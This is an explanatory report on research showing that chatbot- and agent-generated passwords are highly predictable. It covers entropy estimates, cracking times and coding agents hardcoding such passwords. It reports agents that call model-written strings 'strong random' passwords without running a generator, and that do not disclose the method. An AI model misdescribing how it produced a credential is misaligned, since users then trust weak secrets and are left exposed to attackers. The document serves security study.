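# AI-Generated Passwords: What Irregular's 2026 Findings Mean for Users and AI Agents

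## What did Irregular find about passwords made by chatbots?

An AI-made password is one that a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes directly as text. It looks like the output of a password manager, with a dozen or two letters, digits and symbols in no evident order, but it is produced very differently. This matters for security because attackers who know which passwords are likely can try those first. The main evidence comes from *Vibe Password Generation*, which the AI security company Irregular published in February 2026. Irregular asked three leading models for passwords, 50 times each. All three kept producing variations on a few patterns, and one gave the same password in more than a third of its answers. Irregular also found that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, sometimes put such passwords into the programs they build.

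### Two ways of choosing characters

A password manager builds passwords from random bits. These come from a secure random generator in the computer's operating system, which collects unpredictable data, such as tiny variations in the timing of hardware events, and uses a cryptographic algorithm to expand it into a long stream of bits. To choose from 70 characters, for example, the password manager can number them from 0 to 69 and take seven bits from the stream, which make a number from 0 to 127. If the number is 70 or more, the password manager discards it and tries again. Otherwise, it adds the matching character to the password. Every character then has a 1 in 70 chance of appearing at each position, regardless of what came before it. KeePass' *Generation Based on Character Sets*, a help page for a free password manager, describes how the user ticks the kinds of character to allow and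 the program picks at random from the combined set.

Engineers measure how unpredictable such a password is in bits of entropy. A fair coin flip has one bit, and each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. One character drawn from 70 equally likely characters has log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits. Sixteen independent draws have 16 × 6.13, or about 98 bits, which means roughly 3 × 10²⁹ possible passwords. These are all equally likely, so no order of guessing is better than any other.

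A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a whole word in ordinary prose but usually a single character in a password. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the conversation so far. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token.

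The process does involve chance, but the odds are uneven. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to whatever tends to come next in text, which makes some characters far more likely than others at every point in a password. In one reply that Irregular examined, GPT-5.2 gave the lower-case letter v a 46% chance of being the first character. If 70 characters were equally likely, that chance would have been 1.4%.

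Consistent preferences for particular characters can make a model repeat whole passwords. If each character in a 16-character password has a 94% chance of being chosen at its turn, the model will produce that exact password about 37% of the time (0.94¹⁶), which is close to the rate seen with Claude.

### Fifty requests to each model

Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password." to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each request started a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. Irregular published one password from each reply, in three lists of 50, so anyone can check its description against them. The table gives counts from those lists.

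| Model | Distinct strings out of 50 | Copies of the most frequent string | Commonest opening | Length in characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | `G7$kL9#m` (26 strings) | 14 to 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | `vQ` (25 strings) | 16 to 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | `K` or `k` (41 strings) | 14 to 18 |

Claude's most frequent string was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`. Three other strings came up twice each, and 26 came up once each. With 50 truly random 16-character passwords, the chance of any repeat is about 4 in 10²⁷.

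The strings that differed were mostly near-copies. More than half of the 50 answers began with the same eight characters, `G7$kL9#m`. Another seven began with `k7#Tm9$` and five with `g7#Lm9$k`, so three openings account for 38 answers. The characters `L`, `9`, `m`, `2`, `$` and `#` appeared in every string. Counting capitals and small letters separately, 30 of the 52 letters never appeared.

None of Claude's 50 strings used the same character twice. Irregular suggests that Claude may avoid repeats because the strings then look more random. Only about one in six truly random 16-character strings from a 70-character set would have no repeats. KeePass offers "each character must occur at most once" as a setting and lists it among those that reduce security. On its own, this rule removes under three of the 98 bits. Nearly all of Claude's weakness comes from how few characters are likely at each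 position.

GPT-5.2 usually offered three to five passwords in one reply. Irregular collected 135 in total and analysed the first from each of the 50 replies. Only one of these appeared twice, but 44 began with `v`, and 45 had `7!` as their third and fourth characters. Most also repeated a pattern of two letters, a digit and a symbol, as in `vQ7!mZ2#tL9@pR6$wX1&`.

Gemini 3 Flash produced no exact repeats, but 41 of its strings started with K or k (20 uppercase, 21 lowercase). Irregular describes this share as "almost half", which fits either case alone but understates the total. Just over half of the strings began with `kP9` or `K#7`, and two strings in the list were identical except for a `$` at the end of one.

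Repeats alone are not enough to rank the models or to show that GPT and Gemini passwords are strong. A sample of fifty is likely to contain an exact repeat only if some string is very common. A model that spread its answers over a million similar strings would rarely repeat itself in a test this size, yet a million possibilities is only about 20 bits of entropy. Irregular estimated about 20 bits for one GPT-5.2 password and about 27 for one from Claude.

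Two smaller tests covered other Google models. Gemini 3 Pro's password came with a warning not to rely on it because it had been "processed through servers". Irregular points out that this misdescribes the risk, because the password would be weak even if nobody had intercepted it. The image generator Nano Banana Pro, asked for a picture of a sticky note with a secure password on it, tended to draw the famously easy password from an xkcd comic about password strength. When Irregular asked for a random password instead, the notes usually showed the familiar Gemini patterns.

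### What the test can support

Several news reports describe a different experiment from the published one. Gizmodo's *AI-Generated Passwords Are Apparently Quite Easy to Crack* and TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password* both report that Irregular asked for 16-character passwords with a mixture of character types. TechSpot gives the length as 6. The published prompt is four words long and does not specify a length or character types, and the answers range from 14 to 24 characters. Irregular may have tried other, unpublished prompts, but the reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the four-word prompt. Gizmodo also says the researchers asked Claude for 50 unique passwords. That would be a different test, because a model writing a single long list has its earlier answers in its context and can avoid repeating them.

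Fifty samples are enough to show that the output is badly skewed, but too few to measure the skew precisely. One password appeared 18 times, or 36% of the sample, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. The test also used only one short prompt. A request for "a 20-character password for my bank" gives the model different text to continue, so it may produce a different set of common passwords.

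Irregular reached the models through programming interfaces, which developers use to connect their own software to a model. It used Amazon's cloud service for Claude and OpenAI's developer platform for GPT-5.2. The consumer apps add hidden instructions to every conversation, and Irregular warns in a footnote that Claude may behave slightly differently there. Irregular ran the main tests at a temperature of 0.7, a common value for the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token.

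GitGuardian, a company that searches code for leaked passwords and keys, repeated the experiment on a larger scale and found the same bias. It collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models made by 11 providers. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest uniqueness score, at 35%. The GPT-5 family never repeated a password but still reused the same fragments.

The specific strings differed between the two samples, however. Every Claude Opus password in the GitGuardian sample began with a lower-case letter, whereas more than half of Irregular's began with a capital G. The fragment `vQ7!mZ` appeared in 6% of GitGuardian's GPT-5.2 passwords and in 21 of the 50 on Irregular's list. The general finding looks solid across models and set-ups, but `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` and its 36% frequency come from prompting one model in one way.

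### Why two sets of numbers are in circulation

The first public account of the research gave different figures from Irregular's own write-up. Sky News's *Are you using an AI-generated password?* (Manthorpe, 2026), published on 18 February 2026, reported that 50 passwords from Claude included only 23 distinct ones, and that `K9#mPx$vL2nQ8wR` appeared 10 times. Malwarebytes' *AI-generated passwords are a security risk* (2026) repeated those numbers a day later. Slashdot's *LLM-Generated Passwords Look Strong but Crack in Hours, Researchers Find* (2026) and ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn* gave Irregular's figures of 30 distinct passwords and 18 copies of one password.

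None of the four Claude passwords that Manthorpe quotes from Irregular's sample appears in the published list, so Irregular must have run at least two batches, and neither pair is a misprint of the other. The batch Manthorpe quotes from most likely came from an earlier Claude model. Its passwords begin with `K9#mP` or `K9$mP`, and Irregular reports that passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the versions before the one in its main test, often begin with the similar `K7#mP9`.

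This inference is not strong. Neither Irregular nor Sky News says which model produced the earlier batch. Two strings in the published Opus 4.6 list begin `K9$m`, and in ten further runs at a higher temperature, the same model produced one beginning `K9$mP`. A different prompt or interface might also explain the difference, since GitGuardian's strings differ so much from Irregular's for nominally the same model. The figures of 30 and 18 are better to cite because the full list behind them is public.

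Sky News also asked Claude for a password, and the first answer was `K9#mPx@4vLp2Qn8R`. Its first six characters match those of the most repeated password in the batch Irregular had given Sky. One sample is normally weak evidence, but a random draw from 70 characters would match those six only about once in 118 billion attempts. Sky therefore found the same pattern outside Irregular's own tests, whichever version of Claude it used.

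### Why strength checkers rate these passwords highly

Irregular ran a Claude password through two widely used strength checkers. KeePass rated it at around 100 bits, an excellent score, and the open-source zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take "centuries". A checker that Manthorpe tried on a Claude password estimated 129 million trillion years.

The code and documentation of the two checkers show where such numbers come from. Wheeler (2012) explains that *zxcvbn* searches a password for patterns people are known to use, such as dictionary words, names, common passwords, keyboard runs like `qwerty`, repeats, sequences, years and dates. Each match gets a low score, based on how many guesses an attacker who knew the pattern would need. The program treats the remaining characters as random. In Wheeler's example, `stockwell4$eR123698745`, it recognises a surname at the start and a path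 across the number pad at the end, and treats only the `4$eR` in the middle as random.

`G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` contains no surname or keyboard run. A checker of this design matches no part of the string to a known pattern, so it gives the password the same score as one that a secure random generator actually produced.

KeePass's password checker, defined in *QualityEstimation.cs*, works similarly. It looks for repeated chunks, long numbers, sequences and popular passwords, then assigns bits to the remaining characters by type and adds bits for the order in which the types occur. Claude's string contains exactly four capital letters, four lowercase letters, four digits and four symbols. If it contains no popular password, the formula gives about 71 bits for the characters and 32 for their arrangement, for a total of 103, in line with the rating Irregular reported. An even split between the four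 types gives the highest possible score for arrangement. The checker also lowers the score when a character repeats, which never happens in Claude's passwords. So the regularities that someone would notice across 50 of Claude's passwords raise the score of each password when it is checked alone.

Better pattern lists could close some of this gap, but a password's strength depends on how it was chosen, which a single password does not reveal. Goldberg, a security specialist at the maker of the password manager 1Password, gave an example in *Understanding password strength meters*, a forum post written well before chatbots. If someone flips a coin to choose between two long, random-looking passwords, any meter will rate the result as extremely strong, yet an attacker who knows the method needs at most two guesses. Meters can also rate passwords too low. Goldberg noted that 1Password's meter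 badly underrated passwords from the app's own generator because it assumed that a human had made up every password.

Wheeler (2016) compared estimates from the password checker *zxcvbn* with real guessing attacks on leaked passwords and found the estimates accurate up to about 100,000 guesses. That is enough to steer people away from passwords an attacker could guess at a login page. An estimate of "centuries" involves far more guesses, and for a string with no familiar pattern, it depends entirely on the assumption that someone picked the characters at random.

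## How many guesses does a chatbot's password withstand?

Irregular estimates that a password from Claude Opus 4.6 has about 27 bits of entropy and one from GPT-5.2 has about 20. If these estimates are right, the passwords would withstand about 134 million and 1 million guesses, compared with around 10²⁹ for 16 truly random characters. Both estimates are rough, and the one for Claude is probably too high. They are also averages. A single password made up 36% of Claude's answers, and an attacker who tried it first would crack any account that used it in one guess. How long the guessing takes depends on whether the attacker has to use a live login page or has a stolen copy of the service's password file.

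### Claude: 27 bits from counting characters

Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to Claude's token probabilities, so Irregular estimated them from its 50 sample passwords. It used Shannon's formula for entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible character at one position in a password. The entropy of that position is the sum of p log₂ p over all the characters, with the sign reversed. It ranges from zero, if one character is certain to appear, to 6.13 bits, if all 70 are equally likely.

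In the published list, the first character is `G` 26 times, `k` nine times and `g` seven times, while `x`, `T`, `K` and `j` appear there twice each. With those shares, the formula gives:

0.52 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 2.47 + 0.14 × 2.84 + 4 × (0.04 × 4.64) ≈ 2.08 bits

That is about as unpredictable as a choice among four equally likely characters. Irregular did the same for every position, and the results added up to about 27 bits.

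Adding up the bits for each position like this is correct only if the characters are independent, and Claude's are not. In the list, `G`, `k`, `g`, `x` and `j` are always followed by `7`, `T` by `$`, and `K` by `9`. Anyone who knows the first character therefore knows the second, but this method still counts 0.48 bits for it.

This double counting builds up over the first eight characters, whose separate positions add up to 10.4 bits. The list contains only 13 different eight-character openings, and applying Shannon's formula to whole openings gives 2.6 bits. Using that figure for the first half of the password lowers the total from 27 bits to just under 20, which still ignores any links among the later characters.

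The small sample, by contrast, tends to make entropy estimates too low, because fifty passwords can't include every character that Claude would occasionally choose. The Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for sample size, adds only about 1.5 bits to the position-by-position total, though the underestimate is severe for whole passwords. Shannon's formula gives only 4.0 bits for the frequencies of the 30 distinct passwords, but a sample of 50 can never give more than 5.6 bits (log₂ 50), even from a perfect random generator.

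The true entropy for this model, prompt and temperature is probably between 4 bits and a little over 20. Narrowing that range would take a much larger sample.

### GPT-5.2: 20 bits from the model's own probabilities

OpenAI's developer platform can return the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step. Irregular used this feature on one GPT-5.2 reply, whose first password was `V7m#Qp4!zL9@tR2^xN6$`.

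At the first position, `v` had a probability of 46.3%, and the tokens outside the top five shared 18.7%. Irregular treated that remainder as a sixth option and calculated 2.19 bits of entropy, which made this the least predictable of the 20 positions. Most of the others had less than one bit, which makes them easier to guess than a coin flip, and the 15th character had a 99.7% chance of being `2`. The total was about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for 20 random characters.

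This method accounts for the links between characters, because the model computes each character's probability given the characters before it. Its main weakness is that it relies on a single reply, which looks unusual. Of the 50 GPT-5.2 passwords that Irregular published, 44 begin with `v` and one with `V`. If `v` had a 46% chance each time, 44 would be practically impossible. The words before the password may have been different in this reply, or Irregular may have used a different temperature. Across the published list, the first character has only about 0.6 bits of entropy, so a more typical reply might have had fewer than 20 bits in total.

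Treating the remainder as one option, by contrast, understates the entropy, because it leaves out the uncertainty about which of the less likely characters will appear. If the remaining 18.7% were spread evenly over the other 65 characters in a set of 70, the first position would have 3.3 bits of entropy instead of 2.19. The error is much smaller at positions where the top five tokens account for nearly all the probability.

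Irregular also gives 0.004 bits for the 15th character, but a 99.7% chance corresponds to about 0.03. The lower number is the formula's result for the `2` alone, without the other possible characters. The error hardly affects the total.

Twenty bits is a fair rough figure for the reply that Irregular examined. It is much weaker evidence about GPT-5.2's passwords in general.

### Why an average can mislead

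Converting bits into a number of guesses works well when all possible passwords are about equally likely, but the result can be very inaccurate when one password is far more common than the rest.

A hypothetical generator that returns one fixed string 36% of the time and otherwise picks at random from 2⁴⁰ strings (about a trillion) has an entropy of 0.94 + 0.64 × 40, or about 26.5 bits, which is close to Irregular's figure for Claude. But more than a third of its users get a password that is guessed on the first try, and the rest get one that takes half a trillion guesses on average. Hardly any get one that takes around 134 million guesses.

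Claude's less common passwords are much more concentrated than an even spread over a trillion possibilities. The 32 answers other than its most common password included three matching pairs, which would almost never happen with an even spread. But its most common password is just as easy to guess as the fixed string in the example.

Min-entropy measures how well a password resists the first guess. It is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely password. If that password's share is 36%, min-entropy is about 1.5 bits. The plausible range for the true share is 24% to 50%, which gives a min-entropy between 2.1 and 1.0 bits. For a truly random 16-character password, min-entropy and ordinary entropy are both 98 bits.

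GPT-5.2 has no such obvious favourite, and the single repeat in Irregular's list is not enough to estimate how often its most common password appears. GitGuardian's larger test gives a loose upper limit. If one string made up more than about 2.4% of a model's answers, a sample of 200 would contain it at least twice in 95% of cases, and GitGuardian found no repeats from the GPT-5 family. That implies a min-entropy above roughly 5 bits, but it could be far higher.

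An attacker also has to choose the right password to try for the model and prompt. For example, Irregular's most frequent password would have matched none of the Claude Opus passwords that GitGuardian collected.

### Guessing at a login page

An attacker who has only the login page must send each guess to the service, which can refuse to accept more. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets a limit in SP 800-63B, the part of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (revision 4, 2025) that covers logins. Under the chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a service must disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account, and agencies may choose a lower limit. NIST wrote the guidelines for US government services, and other websites may set their own limits.

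An attacker with a hundred guesses has about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of finding a password drawn evenly from 2²⁷ possibilities. With 2²⁰ possibilities, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. If the password is the one Claude generates most often, an attacker can guess it on the first try, and no workable limit on attempts can prevent that.

The limit also applies to each account separately. An attacker can try one likely password on 100,000 accounts and use up only one attempt on each. The number of accounts this opens depends on how many of them use that exact password, which neither of Irregular's estimates measures. The count of failed attempts should also restart after a successful login, so a patient attacker may get more than 100 guesses at an account whose owner logs in regularly.

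A more useful NIST rule requires services to check a password, when someone sets it, against a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones and reject any match. A service could add `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` to its blocklist today, but the rule requires comparing the entire password, so a version with one character changed would get through unless it was also on the list. NIST's minimum length would not help much either, because it is 15 characters when a password is the only login factor, and 45 of Claude's 50 strings are at least that long.

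### Guessing against a stolen file

A well-run service stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the service hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses the same way on their own computers, where the login page's limits don't apply. How fast they can guess depends on the hash function and the hardware.

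Older hash functions such as MD5 are very fast to compute. *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, by Specops, which sells password-security software, lists benchmarks from the cracking program hashcat. One RTX 5090, a high-end gaming graphics card, can test 219.5 billion MD5 guesses a second, or 27.7 billion with the newer SHA-256. Data-centre chips built for AI were slower than the gaming card on both, although they cost around ten times as much.

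Bcrypt was designed for passwords and is deliberately slow. Each step up in its adjustable cost setting doubles the work per guess. The Specops table gives 304,800 bcrypt guesses a second for one RTX 5090, but hashcat's standard benchmark uses a cost of 5, which is lower than most services use. At a cost of 10, each guess takes 32 times as much work. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a hashcat forum post, reports about 9,900 guesses a second at that setting, close to what the benchmark implies.

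Hive Systems' *Are Your Passwords in the Green?* (2026), a security company's annual table of cracking times, uses a larger set-up of two rented machines with eight RTX 5090s each. Together, the machines made 138,675 guesses a second against bcrypt with a work factor of 10. The table below applies these speeds to Irregular's two estimates and to a truly random 16-character password. It shows the time needed to try every possibility; on average, an attacker would succeed about halfway through.

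| Hash and hardware | Guesses per second | 20 bits | 27 bits | 98 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD5, one card (Specops) | 219.5 billion | 5 microseconds | 0.6 milliseconds | 46 billion years |
| SHA-256, one card (Specops) | 27.7 billion | 38 microseconds | 5 milliseconds | 360 billion years |
| Bcrypt at cost 10, one card (maxdha) | 9,900 | 1.8 minutes | 3.8 hours | 10¹⁸ years |
| Bcrypt at cost 10, 16 cards (Hive Systems) | 138,675 | 8 seconds | 16 minutes | 7 × 10¹⁶ years |

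Irregular writes that a standard computer would crack a 27-bit password in seconds. In a footnote, it says this assumes a simple hash function and no limit on attempts. With MD5, cracking the password would take even less time. With bcrypt, it would take hours on one graphics card or 16 minutes on the 16-card set-up, which would cost about $2.30 at Hive Systems' rental price.

Many services use stronger settings than the table assumes. Hive Systems lists default costs of 10 for OpenBSD and Auth0, 11 for SuperTokens, and 12 for PHP and Laravel. At 12, each guess takes four times as long as at 10, so the 16 minutes become a little over an hour, and a 27-bit password is still unsafe.

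Hashing passwords with bcrypt at a cost factor of 10 instead of MD5 makes each guess about 22 million times slower on one graphics card, which is equivalent to adding roughly 24 bits of entropy to every password. AI-generated passwords need this extra protection, unlike random 16-character ones. With bcrypt, an AI-generated password is about as hard to crack as a random password of seven or eight letters and digits hashed with MD5.

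Services also add a salt, a value stored with each hash that differs between accounts, so two people with the same password have different hashes. Without salts, an attacker can hash a guess once and compare the result with every hash in the file. Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* (2026) says that cracking every password in a set this way takes little longer than cracking one. With salts, the attacker has to hash each guess separately for each account.

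Salting protects accounts well when each one takes millions of guesses to crack, but it helps little when a single guess has a good chance of working. The 16 graphics cards in the Hive Systems test could try the password Claude generates most often on a million salted bcrypt accounts in about seven seconds.

NIST also recommends a measure that would protect even that string. The service can run each hash through an extra step that uses a secret key and store the key separately, preferably in dedicated hardware. An attacker who steals the hashes but not the key then has no practical way to check guesses offline.

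The times for 20 and 27 bits also apply only if the attacker has a list of guesses that starts with the model's likely passwords. Irregular did not build such a list or report cracking any hashes; it calculated the times from its entropy estimates. An attacker who tries every combination of characters in a fixed order would need much closer to the times in the 98-bit column.

A Hive Systems test shows how much the order of guesses matters. According to the company's table, a random eight-character password with letters, digits and symbols could take up to 132 years to crack if hashed with bcrypt. Trying predictable guesses first cracked one such string, `o#mA24ft`, in about three seconds on a single card. Hive Systems doesn't explain how that string came to be among the early guesses, so the test is weak evidence of how easy it is to compile a good list. It does show that a slow hash gives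 little protection to a password near the top of such a list.

### What Kaspersky measured in 2025

Almost a year before Irregular's study, Alexey Antonov, who leads a data science team at the security company Kaspersky, generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek and ran them through a machine-learning program that rates password strength. The program rated 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's too weak to withstand a sophisticated attacker (Kaspersky, 2025).

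Kaspersky's announcement doesn't make clear whether the 1,000 passwords were the total or the number per model. Either number would be enough to show a real difference between ChatGPT and the other two models. The lack of a stated threshold for the AI-made passwords is a bigger problem. Kaspersky says that the same program had found almost 60% of passwords crackable within an hour in 2024, but not whether it also used one hour as the threshold here. The percentages therefore can't be converted into guesses or bits and compared with Irregular's figures.

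For its 2024 study of leaked passwords, Kaspersky combined brute force, the strength checker zxcvbn and a "smart guessing" algorithm that learns from data. According to Kaspersky's 2026 article, such algorithms are trained on leaked passwords, so they try the most common human patterns first. A test like this catches AI-generated passwords that resemble human ones, but a string like the one Claude generated most often could pass it, just as it passes zxcvbn. The 67% of ChatGPT passwords that passed could still have been easy to guess for an attacker who had studied ChatGPT's output.

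Some of the failures had simple causes. Antonov found that 26% of ChatGPT's passwords, 32% of Llama's and 29% of DeepSeek's lacked a special character or digits, even though the models recommended including them. Llama and DeepSeek also sometimes wrote passwords shorter than the 12 characters they advised. None of Claude's 50 passwords in Irregular's list has either fault, but Claude still repeated itself.

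Kaspersky's 2026 study gives a rough comparison with passwords that people use. It covered 231 million unique passwords leaked between 2023 and 2026 and assumed MD5 hashes and a single RTX 5090. On that basis, 48% could be cracked within a minute and 60% within an hour, while 23% would last more than a year. DeepSeek's and Llama's passwords look worse and ChatGPT's look better, but this ranking is only suggestive because no threshold was stated for the AI-made passwords. Kaspersky also sells a password manager, which both publications recommend.

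## What happens when a coding agent needs a password?

A coding agent can get a secure password by running one short command, but it sometimes makes up the password itself, as a chatbot would. Irregular saw this with agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that changing one word of a request could change which method an agent used. If the user asked for a database and never mentioned passwords, the password may sit in a configuration file that nobody opens. AI-written software also contains weak stock credentials such as `supersecretkey`, which appear word for word in many different apps.

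### A secure generator, one command away

A coding agent combines a language model with software that runs the commands the model writes and adds their output to the conversation, where the model can read it. The command `openssl rand -base64 24`, for example, makes the widely used OpenSSL toolkit print 32 random characters with 192 bits of entropy. The model then only has to copy the characters.

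But the model first has to generate the command, and it does this by picking likely tokens, as it does for everything else it writes. If a password is a more likely continuation than a command, the user gets a password made by the model. A secure random generator on the same machine doesn't make that password less predictable.

Irregular tried simple password requests on several agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini-CLI and Antigravity, and the code editor Cursor. The table shows the results Irregular describes, which include none specific to Cursor or Antigravity.

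| Agent and model | "Please generate a password" | "Please suggest a password" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | Model wrote the password in the runs described | No result given |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes a secure generator, but several times the model wrote the password | No result given |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | Model usually wrote the password, sometimes ran `openssl rand` | No result given |
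| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Usually `openssl rand` or similar | Model wrote the password |
| Gemini-CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | Usually `openssl rand` | Model wrote the password |

Irregular describes these runs with words such as "typically" and "usually" but doesn't publish rates or say how many times it tried each prompt. The results show that these agents can produce AI-made passwords, but not how often they do, and they aren't enough to rank the two Codex models. The change from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks like a real improvement because the usual method reversed, but it held for only one of the two prompt wordings.

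### The reasons the agents gave

Irregular quotes from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. GPT-5.3-Codex, set to very high reasoning effort, called its output a "strong random password" without having run any tool. Extra reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will identify the problem.

In one run, GPT-5.2-Codex planned to create the password "locally, without external tools", but the model's text is generated on OpenAI's servers, whereas a command such as `openssl rand` would have run on the user's machine. It also planned to confirm with the user, but it asked only about length and character types, so the user had no chance to object to the method. In another run, the password in the model's reasoning differed from the one in its reply, apparently because it wrote a new password when it replied.

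Claude Code with Opus 4.5 reasoned that the request was simple and needed no tools, and its reply didn't mention how it had made the password. The list of commands the agent ran is a better guide to how a password was made than the password's appearance or the model's description of it.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always reliably explain why it did something, so these quotations don't establish the cause. They are consistent with the explanation that a model can easily write 16 characters that look right, so nothing in the task signals that it needs a tool. Multiplying two long numbers is different because a wrong answer can be checked.

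### How the wording changes the method

Gemini-CLI and Claude Code on Opus 4.6 switched from a secure generator to an AI-made password when the prompt said "suggest" instead of "generate". This is possibly because "generate a password" usually describes what password software does, while "suggest" sounds like a request for ideas, but Irregular didn't test that explanation. Most users would treat the two words as interchangeable, so they can't be expected to choose the safer one.

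The effect also appears when a password is only one part of a larger job. Irregular reports that some agents, which it doesn't name, often generated the password securely when asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server" (MariaDB is a widely used database program). When the user instead asked for a MariaDB server and then asked the agent to "configure a root user on the server", the agent might write the password itself.

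One of those requests contains the word "secure", and the other splits the work into two steps. Irregular's description doesn't show which difference matters, so adding "secure" to every prompt is not a proven fix.

### From a request to a deployed password

Suppose a user asks an agent for an app with a MariaDB database. The agent writes a file called `docker-compose.yml`, which tells Docker, a program that runs software in isolated packages called containers, what to start and with which settings. One of those settings is the password for root, the account with full control of the database. In an example that Irregular published, the agent filled it in like this:

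`MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: Rt7xK9mP2vNqL4wB`

To use a secure generator here, the agent would have had to run a command before writing the file, or leave the value blank and arrange for something else to fill it in. Writing 16 plausible characters let it finish the file in one step.

Any string would work as the password, so the database starts and the app connects to it with the same value. A weak database password causes no error, whereas an invented key for an outside service, such as a payment company, would fail the first time the app used it.

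It doesn't look weak, either. Nobody reading one configuration file would notice that it shares the five characters `9mP2v` with `Kx9mP2vQ8nR5tY7w`, a database password that GitGuardian found in public code. Two random 16-character strings of letters and digits would share a run of five characters about once in 6 million pairs, but this match is less surprising than that because GitGuardian picked out its example with a program trained on AI-made passwords.

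Sometimes nobody reads the file at all. In what is often called vibe coding, the user describes what they want and accepts the code without studying it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) collected 9,041 apps from the code-sharing site GitHub in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, using Claude Code or the app-building service Lovable. A root password takes up one line, and the median app had 8,254 lines spread over 100 files. The median time from the first saved change to the last was just over eight days.

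About 11% of the apps had a working public deployment. The researchers inferred from the speed of development that human review before deployment was unlikely, but they didn't observe whether anyone reviewed the code. They also audited 200 of the deployed web apps and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182, so any checks that took place missed a lot. The flaws were of many kinds, and the figure doesn't show how many apps had AI-generated passwords.

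Once the app is online, the danger depends on who can reach the database. With Docker's usual settings, containers in the same project can connect to each other, but outsiders can connect only if the configuration opens a port. Anyone on the internet may then be able to try passwords for root. Without an open port, an attacker has to get in some other way first, and the weak password then makes the break-in worse.

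### Fallback values

A password can also reach a live system through code that appears to follow good practice. Developers commonly keep credentials in environment variables, settings that the computer passes to a program when it starts, so that the code itself contains no secrets. One of Irregular's examples, a small web service written in Python, does this but adds a fallback:

`API_KEY = os.environ.get("API_KEY", "sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d")`

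The program reads the environment variable `API_KEY` and uses the long string if the variable isn't set. If someone forgets to set it, the service starts normally and accepts a key written in its own source code. A reviewer who skims the line may notice the environment variable and miss the hardcoded key.

The key has obvious patterns. Irregular points out that digits and letters alternate for all 24 characters after the prefix, which would happen in only about one in 18 million random strings of hexadecimal characters (0 to 9 and a to f). The key also uses all ten digits before repeating any. Its first six letters are all different, and so are its last six. A generator that always followed these rules would give about 47 bits of entropy instead of 96, although one string can't show that the model always follows them. Here the entropy matters only for keeping outsiders from guessing the key,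 since anyone who can read the code already has it.

Another example is a script for the PostgreSQL database that falls back to `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024` when the user hasn't supplied a password. Irregular says a review should catch this one. It is "Postgres Secure 2024" with digits in place of some letters. A configuration file for Redis, a program that stores data in memory, came with a comment telling the user to replace the password before using it in production, which is sound advice but helps only if someone opens the file.

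Requests for software that works immediately probably encourage these values. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of the risks, notes that hardcoded credentials are a particular problem when users ask for complete working examples. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents build web apps from visual designs, even instructs agents to include working defaults for the database address and signing secret so that the app needs no manual set-up. For keys to outside services, it asks for an obvious placeholder and a demonstration mode instead. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since nobody will use the app afterwards, but a user who asks for the same convenience may deploy the result.

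The behaviour also occurs outside tests. GitGuardian found AI-made passwords hardcoded in public files for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers automatically, and in code changes that listed Claude as a co-author. It judged that the problem was not widespread. In one Terraform file, the AI-made password was the default for the machines the file would create.

### A browser that registers an account

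OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on websites for the user. When Irregular had the agent register an account on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, the agent filled in a password the model had written.

Irregular shows only one example, so it is unclear how often this happens or whether other browsers do the same. Unlike a password in a configuration file, this one protects a person's account on somebody else's website, so how long it would withstand an attack depends on how that site limits login attempts and stores passwords. A user who delegates the whole registration may not think about the password, and so may never replace it.

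### Stock secrets

Most of the strings above look random, but language models also write credentials that don't. In *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), Bogdan Calin of the security company Invicti used several models to generate 20,656 web apps. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%.

Calin described the method in Invicti's podcast episode *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025). He had models list themes, technologies and requirements, then combined items from the lists into many different prompts and varied the temperature. The prompts asked for production-ready software rather than throwaway examples. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen, and generating the apps took about two days.

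Different models tended to repeat different secrets. GPT-5's most common secret was `supersecretjwt`, while Claude Sonnet often wrote `your-secret-key-change-it-in-production`. Some newer models put the name or subject of the app into the phrase, which makes exact repeats rarer but hardly makes the secret harder to guess. The apps also included default logins, such as `admin@example.com` with the password `password`.

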